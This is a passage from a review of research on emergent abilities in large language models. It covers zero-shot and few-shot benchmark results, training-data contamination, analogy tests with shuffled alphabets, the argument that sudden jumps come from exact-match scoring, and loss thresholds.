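In this sense, emergence is very common. Rogers and Luccioni accept that a similar philosophical sense of the word fits language models, but note that it also fits most other deep-learning models, including a simple network that sorts reviews into positive and negative. Such a broad sense cannot explain why three-digit addition appears at one model size rather than another. The argument from sensitivity is also weaker than it looks, because a system can be chaotic in its details but predictable overall, as a gas is. Tiny changes may lead to a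 different set of weights, but Kaplan and colleagues still found that loss follows a smooth curve across models.

Havlík agrees with Krakauer and colleagues that an ability can be emergent without appearing suddenly. But Krakauer and colleagues would call an ability emergent only if someone finds a specific compact mechanism inside the network, while for Havlík it is enough that the whole network can do what its individual neurons cannot.

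| Property | Wei and colleagues | Rogers and Luccioni | Krakauer and colleagues | Havlík |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent in small models, present in large ones | Affirm; this is their definition | Doubt that it shows anything beyond learning | Say it is not enough | Affirms, but denies that it defines emergence |
| Sharp onset | Affirm for many tasks | Doubt; scoring and gaps between model sizes may explain it | Say it is neither necessary nor enough | Affirms for some abilities, but says it is not necessary |
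| Not predictable from smaller models | Affirm | Question the evidence | Say it is unproven and not enough | Affirms for some abilities, but says it is not necessary |
| Not explicitly trained for | Do not require it | Say it is unproven in the strict sense | Say it is unproven and not enough | Treats it as a common accompaniment |
| New level of organisation | Make no claim | Accept a broad version for most deep networks | Require it; find the evidence incomplete | Affirms for deep networks in general |

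## Zero-shot and few-shot learning

A language model can translate a sentence on request without examples in the prompt or fine-tuning for translation. This zero-shot performance is the clearest case of the abilities that surprised researchers, because the model seems to be doing something nobody trained it to do. How surprising it should be depends on what the training text contained and how much the prompt helps.

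### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

The term "zero-shot" is older than large language models. In image recognition, it meant recognising a class of thing that was absent from the training data. Researchers might train a system on photographs of horses, tigers and pandas, then describe a zebra to it as a horse-like animal with black and white stripes. If the system can pick out zebras in new photographs, it has done so with zero training examples of them. The researchers chose which classes to leave out, so they know zebras were new to the system.

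For language models, "zero-shot" means that the prompt has no worked examples. Brown and colleagues also used "one-shot" for a prompt with a single example, and their few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100. They noted that others had used "zero-shot" even for prompts with examples, because the model's parameters stayed the same. None of these definitions limits what the training data may contain.

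Here is one task written as a zero-shot prompt and then as a few-shot prompt:

```
Translate English to French. cheese =
```

```
Translate English to French. bread = pain, apple = pomme, milk = lait, cheese =
```

"Fromage" is by far the most natural continuation of the second prompt, but a model might also continue the first with a definition of cheese or more words to translate. Even people can find an instruction without examples unclear. Brown and colleagues gave the example of asking someone for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash without explaining what it should include.

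### The main experiments, 2019 to 2022

OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first prominent test, in 2019. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues observed that web pages are full of tasks that someone has already done. If a page gives an English sentence followed by its French translation, a model that can translate will predict the French better. A large enough model might therefore learn to translate just by learning to predict text.

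"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" (2019) reports how four language models performed without fine-tuning. The models had 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and were trained on about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On CoQA, a reading comprehension test, the largest model scored 55, compared with 89 for people. It matched or beat three of four systems that other researchers had trained on the test's 127,000 practice questions.

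Other results were much weaker. The researchers prompted GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:" (internet slang for "too long; didn't read") to the end of each one. The summaries scored barely higher than three random sentences from the article, though removing the hint lowered the score by 6.4 points, so it did affect the model's output. In translation from French to English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, compared with 33.5 for the best system trained without paired translations. The translation prompts included example pairs, so this result would now count as few-shot.

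A year later, Brown and colleagues compared zero-shot and few-shot prompts across all eight sizes of GPT-3. The table shows results for four of those sizes on three tests. WebQuestions and TriviaQA consist of factual questions, and in LAMBADA the model has to predict the last word of a passage.

| Parameters | WebQuestions, zero-shot | WebQuestions, few-shot | TriviaQA, zero-shot | TriviaQA, few-shot | LAMBADA, zero-shot | LAMBADA, few-shot |
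|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 1.8% | 5.5% | 4.2% | 7.0% | 42.7% | 22.0% |
| 1.3 billion | 4.6% | 19.6% | 19.7% | 32.1% | 63.6% | 57.0% |
| 13 billion | 8.2% | 33.5% | 41.8% | 57.5% | 72.5% | 81.3% |
| 175 billion | 14.4% | 41.5% | 64.3% | 71.2% | 76.2% | 86.4% |

On WebQuestions, the benefit of examples grows from 4 points in the smallest model to 27 in the largest. On LAMBADA, giving examples as fill-in-the-blank sentences lowers the smallest model's score by about 20 points and raises the largest model's by 10. Brown and colleagues suggested that larger models are better at learning from a prompt. One exception is TriviaQA, where the benefit is largest at 13 billion parameters and then shrinks by more than half.

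The examples do not always help for the same reason. With no examples, GPT-3 scored 19.9 BLEU in translation from Romanian to English. One example raised this to 38.6, and 64 examples added less than a point. Nobody could learn Romanian from one sentence, so GPT-3 must have learned it during training, and the example mainly made clear what to do. (The zero-shot prompt was also worded differently, which may account for some of the gain.)

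In another task, the model had to recover a word with a stray symbol between every two letters. The largest GPT-3 got 8% right with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are rare in ordinary text, so Brown and colleagues thought the model was probably learning this task from the prompt. They could not be certain, and they expected the balance between learning a task and recognising it to vary by task.

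In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tried to improve zero-shot performance with instruction tuning. They took a model with 137 billion parameters and 62 existing datasets, wrote ten instruction templates for each dataset, and sorted the datasets into 12 groups by type of task. To test the model on one type, they fine-tuned a copy on the others. For example, to test whether the model could judge if one sentence follows from another, they left out the datasets for that task and the paraphrase datasets, which they considered too similar.

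The tuned model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on ten. In this comparison, the researchers used labelled examples to choose the best template for each dataset, which made the test a little easier than a strict zero-shot one. Scores on new types of task generally rose as they added more groups of tasks to the fine-tuning, and fell substantially when they fine-tuned on the same data without the instructions.

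FLAN did better than the original model on only three of seven tests that involved finishing a sentence or a similar completion. In those tests the text already makes the task clear, so an instruction adds little. This fits the idea that instruction tuning mostly teaches a model to recognize the task in a prompt. However, Wei, Bosma and colleagues controlled only the fine-tuning data, and the original training text may well have contained examples of the tasks they held out.

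In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed how much a zero-shot score can depend on a few words. They added "Let's think step by step" after each question, let the model write out its working, and then used a second prompt to get the final answer. The table gives their results on two sets of arithmetic word problems for text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

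| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, answer only | 17.7% | 10.4% |
| Eight examples, answers only | 33.8% | 15.6% |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7% | 40.7% |
| Eight examples with working | 93.0% | 48.7% |

Adding the phrase "Let's think step by step" helped far more than giving eight examples that showed answers without reasoning. Fine-tuning on instructions cannot fully explain the gain, because the phrase also raised PaLM's score on GSM8K from 12.5% to 43.0%, and Google had not fine-tuned PaLM on instructions. The phrase did not help with one-step arithmetic, and it lowered the score on a test of common sense from 68.8% to 64.6%.

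The zero-shot scores without the phrase also depended on how the prompt was worded. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, text-davinci-002 scored 12.7% with one way of asking for the final answer and 54.3% with another. A low zero-shot score can therefore mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that the prompt did not elicit it.

### Was the model really never trained on the task?

GPT-2 learned to translate without anyone intending it to, but its training text contained examples of translation. Radford and colleagues searched the text and printed several, including a remark that the word "perfume" sounds somewhat better in French as "parfum". They had removed non-English pages, but about ten megabytes of French remained, some 500 times less than researchers normally used to train translation systems without paired texts.

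Another problem is that the test questions may be in the training text. OpenAI tried to remove them before training GPT-3, but a bug left many in place, and retraining would have cost too much. Brown and colleagues flagged every test item that shared a run of 13 words with the training text and scored the model again on the rest. They flagged more than half of the items in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed.

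Many of the matches were harmless. In three reading tests with over 90% of items flagged, every match the researchers inspected was a source passage without its questions and answers. Questions from the Winograd test, which asks what a pronoun refers to, did leak. The training data contained 132 of the 273 questions in some form, though the score fell by only 2.6% on the items that were not flagged. Brown and colleagues acknowledged that the remaining items might happen to be easier, which would hide the effect of memorisation.

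Removing leaked questions is not enough if the training text contains other examples of the same task. A model trained on thousands of film reviews labelled positive or negative has already been trained to classify reviews, even if none of them is in the test. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) looked for this effect by comparing each model's performance on datasets released before and after its training data was collected. After allowing for difficulty, they found that models did surprisingly well on the older datasets. On classification tasks where contamination was impossible, the models rarely did significantly better than always giving the most common answer, with or without examples in the prompt.

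This is strong evidence against taking early zero-shot scores at face value, but it comes from GPT-3 and other models of that period, and mostly concerns tasks from standard datasets. Other evidence suggests that practice matters more for some abilities than for others. Berti and colleagues describe a study of Pythia, a family of models whose training text is public. The study measured how closely the models' output probabilities followed how often related phrases from questions and answers occurred together in the training text. On TriviaQA the connection was strong, and it grew with model size. On GSM8K and in translation it weakened as models grew, so the larger models were relying less on phrases they had seen together.

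It is even harder to claim that a current model was never trained on a task. Developers now further train chat and reasoning models on large collections of tasks, using fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and some, such as Gamayun's, also add instructions to the original training text. Berti and colleagues report that in Sun and Wang's comparison of thousands of public models, those with such further training scored significantly differently from those without it, but the type of further training made no significant difference. A zero-shot prompt to one of these models still contains no examples, but the model may have been trained on the task many thousands of times.

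### Are the abilities just in-context learning?

*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2024) proposes, more radically, that models handle new tasks through one general capacity to pick up a task from the prompt, combined with remembered facts and a knowledge of language, rather than by acquiring a separate ability for each task.

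Lu and colleagues separated the effects of few-shot examples, instruction tuning and chain-of-thought prompting. They gave 22 tasks to models from four families (GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon), according to Berti and colleagues. Without examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than random guessing on all but two tasks. One exception tested knowledge of Hindu mythology, which a model can recall from memory. The other tested the grammar of sentences with made-up words, which requires knowledge of language but little reasoning. Instruction tuning generally raised scores, but Lu and colleagues did not think it produced real reasoning.

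TU Darmstadt's *LLMs* (2024), a statement from the university where the study was based, presents this as a finding about risk. It reports that there was no evidence that models were developing a general intelligence that would let them plan or think in complex ways. Iryna Gurevych, who led the work with Harish Tayyar Madabushi, stressed that AI could still be a threat, for example as a source of fake news.

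Independent evidence supports the idea that many test scores depend on in-context learning. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers further trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one on Basque with some English and the other on Basque alone. The two ended up equally good at predicting Basque text, but the Basque-only copy lost almost all its in-context learning ability within 2,000 training steps and later scored several points lower on multiple-choice tests.

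The argument is weakest where it infers a missing ability from a low zero-shot score. Removing the examples takes away a chance to learn the task, but also information about what the task is. Kojima and colleagues raised a zero-shot score from 18% to 79% without adding any examples, so examples are not always necessary. Berti and colleagues also question whether the result still applies, since later models are far better at mathematics and science. But those models have had much more training on such problems, so their scores do not show that the abilities arose without that training.

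The abilities could still be emergent even if Lu and colleagues are right about the mechanism. Wei and colleagues use a definition that depends only on scale. It allows help from the prompt, and most of their scaling curves come from few-shot tests. If small models fail at three-digit addition when given examples in the prompt and large ones succeed, the ability meets the definition, whatever the explanation.

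In-context learning itself seems to improve with scale, as the widening gap on WebQuestions suggests. Explaining three-digit addition by in-context learning therefore leaves open why larger models are better at in-context learning. Researchers have tried to answer this by studying how the relevant circuits form during training. A single mechanism that serves many tasks is also one kind of evidence for emergence that Krakauer and colleagues would accept. Lu and colleagues' account would leave fewer emergent abilities than the 137 on Wei's list, but in-context learning may be a better candidate for emergence than the abilities it explains.

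Their argument is stronger against the idea that a model acquires abilities nobody asked for. If a model can do a task only when a user demonstrates it, the user has some control over when the ability appears. That was a reasonable interpretation of the models they tested, but it is much less reassuring for models that developers have trained to plan and reason from instructions without examples.

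### The dispute over analogies

The longest-running test of zero-shot reasoning uses letter puzzles. For example, if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? The usual answer is "i j k m", because the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. Solving the puzzle means finding the rule in one example and applying it to different letters. Researchers still call the test zero-shot because the prompt contains no other solved puzzles.

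*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) tested GPT-3 on letter puzzles, verbal analogies, analogies between stories and a text version of a well-known test with grids of shapes. Groups of 40 to 57 people attempted the same problems, and GPT-3 matched or beat the human average on several types. It had to write its own answers to the letter puzzles and grids, so guessing would have scored close to zero. The researchers concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general capacity for analogy.

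Critics pointed out that the ordinary alphabet appears often in the training text, so a model might continue "i j k" by recall, without using a general rule for finding the next letter. Counterfactual tasks aim to distinguish these explanations by changing a familiar rule while keeping the reasoning the same. For example, a task might define a new alphabet that begins m, q, a, t, z. The letter after "a" is now "t", so "m q a" should change to "m q t". A model should handle the new order if it has learned the abstract rule, but fail if it relies on having seen the usual order.

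A failure on the new version is harder to interpret than a success, because the changed task may be harder for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, it may require looking up each letter in an unfamiliar list. Researchers can control for this by giving people the same problems and by checking that the model correctly answers direct questions about the new rule.

Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet at random and changed some rules to move two letters along instead of one. They argued that if GPT-3 could really reason by analogy, its performance should not depend on the alphabet. They used human participants only to confirm that the problems were fair. GPT-3's results led them to conclude that the original claim might not hold up.

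Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested three generations of GPT models, up to GPT-4, on puzzles that used several altered alphabets. People did better on average than every model, by a large margin on the simplest problems. When asked directly for the letter before or after a given one in an altered alphabet, the models mostly answered correctly, so they had the basic information they needed for the puzzles but failed to use it reliably.

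Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. According to the summary in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026), they found that models did better on shuffled alphabets when they could write and run code for side tasks such as counting. On this view, the earlier models had found the rule but failed to keep track of positions in the list. This is plausible for the harder puzzles, since people got only 51.5% right when the rules involved steps of two. It is less convincing for steps of one, where the models could usually name the next letter when asked.

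Long and colleagues then gave the shuffled-alphabet puzzles to five current models. Each model answered 600 problems with steps of one letter and 600 with steps of two. The GPT-5.4 score comes from its highest reasoning setting, and the other models' scores come from their default settings.

| Model | Steps of one | Steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
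| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

GPT-5.4 makes almost no mistakes, and four of the five models score above the human average on problems with steps of two. Unfamiliar alphabets are therefore no longer an obstacle for the best models. At its lowest reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the problems with steps of one, so some of its success comes from longer reasoning.

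The averages obscure some odd failures, such as on puzzles where the model must find and replace the letter that breaks a sequence. When the sequence moved in steps of two, Qwen3.8-27B solved only 3% of these puzzles, GLM-5.3 solved 7% and Kimi-K3 solved 48%. A model with a fully general grasp of the new alphabet's order should not fail so badly on one use of it, although Long and colleagues caution that accuracy alone does not show why the models failed.

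These later results do not vindicate the original claim about GPT-3. They also cannot show that the ability arose without training, because the puzzles had been public for years and developers may have trained their models on similar ones. Long and colleagues used only one shuffled alphabet. A new set of altered rules would be a stronger test, because a counterfactual task separates reasoning from recall only while the altered rule is unfamiliar to the model.

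Research on models' internals avoids some of these problems. In work described by Berti and colleagues, Yang and colleagues found that models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, solved letter puzzles and other analogies in three stages. Early parts of the network replace the letters or words with abstract variables, middle parts continue the pattern in those variables, and later parts turn the result back into a letter or word. For a pattern such as ABA, a simple decoder could read the variables from the model's activations with over 98% accuracy, even for words the decoder had not been trained on. Four versions of GPT-2, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, had no robust form of the first stage and did poorly on a test of such patterns.

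## The argument that jumps come from the measure

Most of the evidence for sudden jumps comes from tests that give full credit or none. Wei and colleagues thought this could explain the jumps only in part. A year later, three researchers at Stanford argued that it explains far more. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo use "emergent abilities" to mean changes in a model's outputs that are both sharp and unpredictable as models grow. They accept that large models can do things small ones cannot, but doubt that the abilities arrive suddenly. Their argument has four premises:

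1. As the models in a family grow, the probability they give to the correct next token rises smoothly and predictably.
2. Exact match and multiple-choice accuracy convert that probability into a score in a way that can make a smooth rise look sudden.
3. Many tests have too few questions to detect the low scores of small models, and there are too few large models to show the shape of the rise.
4. When researchers score the same outputs with a measure that follows the probability more closely, the jump disappears.

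If all four hold, a jump in a score is not evidence of a sudden change in the models.

### How exact match can produce a jump

Suppose that a model family's loss on each token of an answer falls as a power law, $(N/c)^a$, where $N$ is the number of parameters, $c$ is a constant and $a$ is a negative number. Since the loss is $-\log p$, the probability of the correct token is

$$p = \exp\left(-\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{a}\right)$$

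which climbs smoothly towards 1 as $N$ grows. Schaeffer and colleagues use a power law only as an illustration, and their argument does not depend on that exact form.

If an answer has $L$ tokens and the model has the same independent chance $p$ of getting each one right, its chance of an exact match is about

$$p^L = \exp\left(-L\left(\frac{N}{c}\right)^{a}\right)$$

The alternative measure is edit distance, the fewest tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the model's answer. If the answer has the right length, this is roughly the number of wrong tokens, which averages $L(1-p)$. The table compares the two measures for answers of 5 and 20 tokens.

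| Chance of each correct token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Edit distance, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens | Edit distance, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 2.5 | 0.000001 | 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.0008 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.5 | 0.12 | 2 |
| 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.54 | 0.6 |

For 20-token answers, raising per-token accuracy from 0.5 to 0.7 reduces the average number of wrong tokens from ten to six. The chance of a perfect answer rises about 800-fold, but only to one in 1,250.

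A test of 100 questions would almost certainly miss that improvement, because its resolution, the smallest difference it can measure, is 1%. The model at 0.5 would score zero, and so would the model at 0.7 about 92% of the time. The four scores would typically be near 0%, 0%, 12% and 54%, which looks like an ability that is absent and then appears. A researcher would need about 3,750 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer from the model at 0.7, and about three million for the model at 0.5.

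### Multiple choice and the Brier score

The formula for long answers does not apply to multiple-choice questions, because the model has to get only one token or short phrase right. Accuracy on any one question is a step function. It stays at 0 until the model gives the right option a higher probability than any wrong one, and then it is 1.

The Brier score has no such step. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options:

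$$B = \sum_i (y_i - p_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to option $i$, and $y_i$ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower Brier score is better. With two options, Schaeffer and colleagues use the simpler form $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct option; this is half the full sum. If $p$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.8, this simpler score falls from 0.64 to 0.36, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.04. Accuracy goes from 0 to 1 as $p$ rises from 0.49 to 0.51, but the Brier score hardly changes.

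However, a step on each question does not necessarily produce a jump on the whole test. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a benchmark score as the probability that an underlying continuous score exceeds a threshold. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, models will cross the threshold at different sizes on different questions, and the average will rise gradually. A sharp jump requires models to cross the threshold on many questions at about the same size, and the scoring rule alone does not explain why they would.

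### Rescoring the evidence

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested their explanation on the four sizes of GPT-3 that were publicly available at the time, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance on answers of four or five digits seemed to jump. When the researchers scored the same outputs by edit distance, performance improved steadily. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models beat chance. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as $p^L$ implies.

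The extra questions are good evidence that some scores of "zero" were small positive numbers. The evidence for smoothness is weaker, because four models are too few to distinguish a steady climb from one with a bend. The two largest also differ 26-fold in size. GPT-3's sharpest rise in two-digit addition came between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, but this experiment had no 13-billion-parameter model.

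Edit distance is also a crude form of partial credit. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) illustrates the case for partial credit with 100 + 278, for which 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. But if each digit is a token, 978 is also one edit away from the correct answer, 378, so it would score the same as 376.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a broader test on the published results of BIG-Bench. At most five of its tasks' 39 preferred measures showed possible emergence. They then found that exact match and multiple-choice accuracy accounted for over 92% of the emergent cases among the hand-classified tasks from *137 emergent abilities of large language models*.

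That figure doesn't settle what causes the jumps, because if most BIG-Bench tasks use one of these two measures, most jumps would appear under them anyway. It is more useful to compare different scores for the same task and model. Schaeffer and colleagues did this for LaMDA, whose outputs were available, on multiple-choice tasks where its accuracy had jumped. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score.

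LaMDA's Brier score could improve smoothly without the model gradually learning to pick the right answer. Like the loss, the Brier score improves when a model that is only guessing becomes less confident. In its simpler form, the score averages 0.49 when a model guesses between two options with 99% confidence, and 0.25 when it gives each option a probability of 50%. The larger LaMDA models did give less extreme probabilities, which could account for some of the smooth improvement.

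Schaeffer and colleagues also suggested that some reported jumps could be due to chance, because researchers had so many results to search through. They counted at least 220 tasks, about 40 measures per task and about ten model families. That makes roughly 88,000 combinations, although the paper puts the number at about a million.

Finally, they tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities. They trained small networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size, but when they counted how many reconstructions had an error below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. They got similar results with handwritten characters and digits by giving credit only if a network classified every image in a group correctly.

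The image experiments show that a scoring rule can turn smooth improvement into a jump, but they cannot show that this happened in any particular language task, especially since the researchers chose the rules to produce jumps.

### Equal and independent tokens

The formula $p^L$ assumes that a model's chance of getting a token right does not depend on the other tokens. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that this is false. In *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo asked the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to multiply pairs of five-digit numbers. On average, it gave the correct last digit a probability of 0.13. When they supplied all the earlier digits of the answer, the probability rose to 0.43. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so the earlier digits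 should have made no difference.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in longer tasks. The researchers gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word at a time and asked for the running total. Models made more mistakes when the researchers planted wrong totals earlier in the conversation. This happened even with larger models, but not with reasoning models, which could work through each step before answering.

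Calculating the probability of an exact match doesn't require assuming that tokens are independent. It is the probability that the first token is correct, times the probability that the second is correct given the first, and so on. Researchers only need to measure each probability with the earlier tokens correct, which is also how training calculates the loss. Edit distance is harder to model because it depends on what the model does after a mistake.

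The assumption that every token is equally hard is more problematic. In *Language Models are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two models to multiply three- to five-digit numbers. The models got the first and last digits of the answer right over 95% of the time, but their accuracy on middle digits fell to about 10%.

Suppose a model has a 99% chance of getting each of nine digits right and a 10% chance on the tenth. Its average accuracy per digit is about 90%, so $p^L$ predicts a perfect answer 35% of the time, while the true figure is 9%. Now suppose a slightly larger model gets the tenth digit right 99% of the time too. Exact match rises from 9% to 90%, but edit distance only falls from 0.99 to 0.10, less than one token out of ten. A smooth curve can therefore be as misleading as a jagged one. If a model suddenly learned to carry, for example, exact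 match could reveal the change while edit distance made it look minor.

### How sharp a jump the formula allows

Many smooth curves are too shallow to produce a jump, even when answers are scored by exact match. On the logarithmic axis that most scaling curves use for model size, a longer answer moves the exact-match curve towards larger models without making it steeper. Its steepness depends on how fast the loss falls.

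If the loss on an answer's tokens fell only as fast as Kaplan and colleagues' loss on general text, about 5% per doubling of parameters, exact match could rise by at most about two percentage points per doubling, however long the answer. GPT-3's score in two-digit addition rose by 44 points when its size roughly doubled from 6.7 to 13 billion parameters. A 2026 presentation on the paper by Stanford's ReFORM Reading Group gives an example of a very sharp curve, but its constants would cut the loss at least twentyfold per doubling.

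If the formula is taken at face value, GPT-3's score of 11.9% corresponds to a total loss of 2.13 on the answer, and its score of 55.5% corresponds to 0.59. The loss therefore fell by 72% in that one doubling of model size, after falling by only 31% over the previous fivefold increase. Some of this acceleration could come from a further threshold. If the software always outputs the most probable token, a digit can go from always wrong to always right as soon as the correct token becomes the most probable. But a smooth loss on general text is not enough to explain the jump. Researchers would have to measure the probabilities on the sums themselves, which could start to improve faster at a certain model size.

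### Smooth is not the same as predictable

Schaeffer and colleagues tried to explain away both the sharpness and the unpredictability of emergent abilities, but a curve that looks smooth afterwards may still have been hard to forecast. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that their paper does not explain which measures will improve abruptly, or when, and that in this sense the abilities are still unpredictable.

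Per-token accuracy changes smoothly, but under this formula a small error in predicting it becomes a large error in predicting the exact-match score. For a 20-token answer, a predicted per-token accuracy of 0.95 implies a score of 36%, while 0.97 implies 54% and 0.99 implies 82%.

Later evidence also suggests that a smooth measure does not guarantee a successful forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) found that using the Brier score was not enough to make multiple-choice performance predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) found that task performance closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of the cases they examined.

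### When only a perfect answer will do

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023), Wei accepts that some jumps become smooth under another measure, but denies that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but Wei argues that partial credit does little to show whether a model can add, and that any rule for awarding it would be arbitrary. Wei says that a measure that improves smoothly would matter a great deal if researchers could use it to predict the exact-match score, but had seen no substantial evidence that they could.

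In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jumps may grow steadily with practice, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks are like the hurdle because they require a series of correct steps, and one mistake can ruin the result. Barak adds that people often do not know how to break a task into simpler, predictable parts until someone has solved it. Researchers might therefore forecast a model's loss precisely and still not know which new tasks it will be able to do.

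Small gains in reliability can be worth a lot in such tasks. If a model has the same chance $p$ of getting each step right and never corrects a mistake, Sinha and colleagues calculate that it can complete about

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

steps with a 50% chance of making no errors. Raising $p$ from 0.99 to 0.999 lifts this from 69 steps to 693. On a test of single steps, the same gain would be less than one percentage point. In their running-total task, nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first step, but the larger ones kept going for many more steps.

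Real tasks do not follow this formula closely. The philosopher Toby Ord had suggested that AI agents have a constant chance of failing in each unit of time, which is equivalent to a constant $p$. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Ord withdrew the suggestion after an analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the failure rate falls as a task continues. This makes agents better at very long tasks than the constant-rate model implies, but worse at short ones. It is therefore very uncertain how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability, the level Ord says much useful work requires.

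These arguments justify using thresholded measures, but they do not show that anything changed suddenly inside the model. The athlete in Barak's example improved gradually. Exact match is better for judging whether someone can rely on a model's sums, while a continuous measure is usually better for checking whether smaller models were improving. Some thresholds also reflect the test more than how the output will be used, since a translation can be useful with a word or two out of place, even though a wrong digit ruins a bank transfer. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged that the best measure may depend on what people want, and knew of no studies on whether people's own judgements have such thresholds.

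Wei's remaining objection is that some jumps remain when the measure changes. In one BIG-Bench task, transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, the loss has a large kink. Wei also cites the jumps that remained under partial credit in the 2022 paper, but these are weaker evidence than the kink, because some of the partial-credit measures behave much like thresholds. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated BLEU, one of those measures, and found that it fell sharply when the error rate per token rose only slightly. BLEU can even give zero to a perfect three-word answer, because it looks for matching runs of four words.

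Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), saying of artificial general intelligence that "we should be able to see it coming". The paper's experiments, on two arithmetic tasks and a set of published benchmarks, cannot support a forecast that broad. Its narrower claim has held up better. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of measure explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

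## Jumps that remain under continuous measures

Some jumps on MMLU remain under continuous measures, so scoring rules do not cause every jump. Two groups have found that scores on this test stay at chance and then rise even under the Brier score, and a third has found that models split into those that do well and those that do poorly under a measure based on loss. Their experiments suggest other causes, including the layout of the questions and random variation during training.

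### A threshold in the loss

Most scaling curves compare models that differ in several ways at once. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, avoided this by training more than 30 models with the same design, tokeniser and mixture of English and Chinese text. Three of the models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. They were trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each and tested about every 43 billion tokens. Another 28 models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

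The researchers then plotted scores on 12 datasets, six in each language, against training loss instead of model size. Points from models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A small model trained on a lot of text does about as well as a large one trained on less, if both reach the same loss.

On eight of the datasets, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a Chinese counterpart called C-Eval, GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three large models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they began to improve. (These are the experiments behind the loss threshold that Berti and colleagues describe.) Du and colleagues write the pattern as

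$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $L$ is the loss, $\eta$ is the threshold, and $f$ rises as the loss falls. The score is on a scale where guessing counts as 0.

They go on to redefine emergence. In their sense, an ability is emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This puts loss where Wei and colleagues had scale, and it fits the later fall in the model size needed for a given score, since a smaller model can reach the same loss by reading more text. The 2022 pattern follows as a special case. If the amount of text is fixed, the scaling law with a floor turns a threshold in loss into a threshold in parameters:

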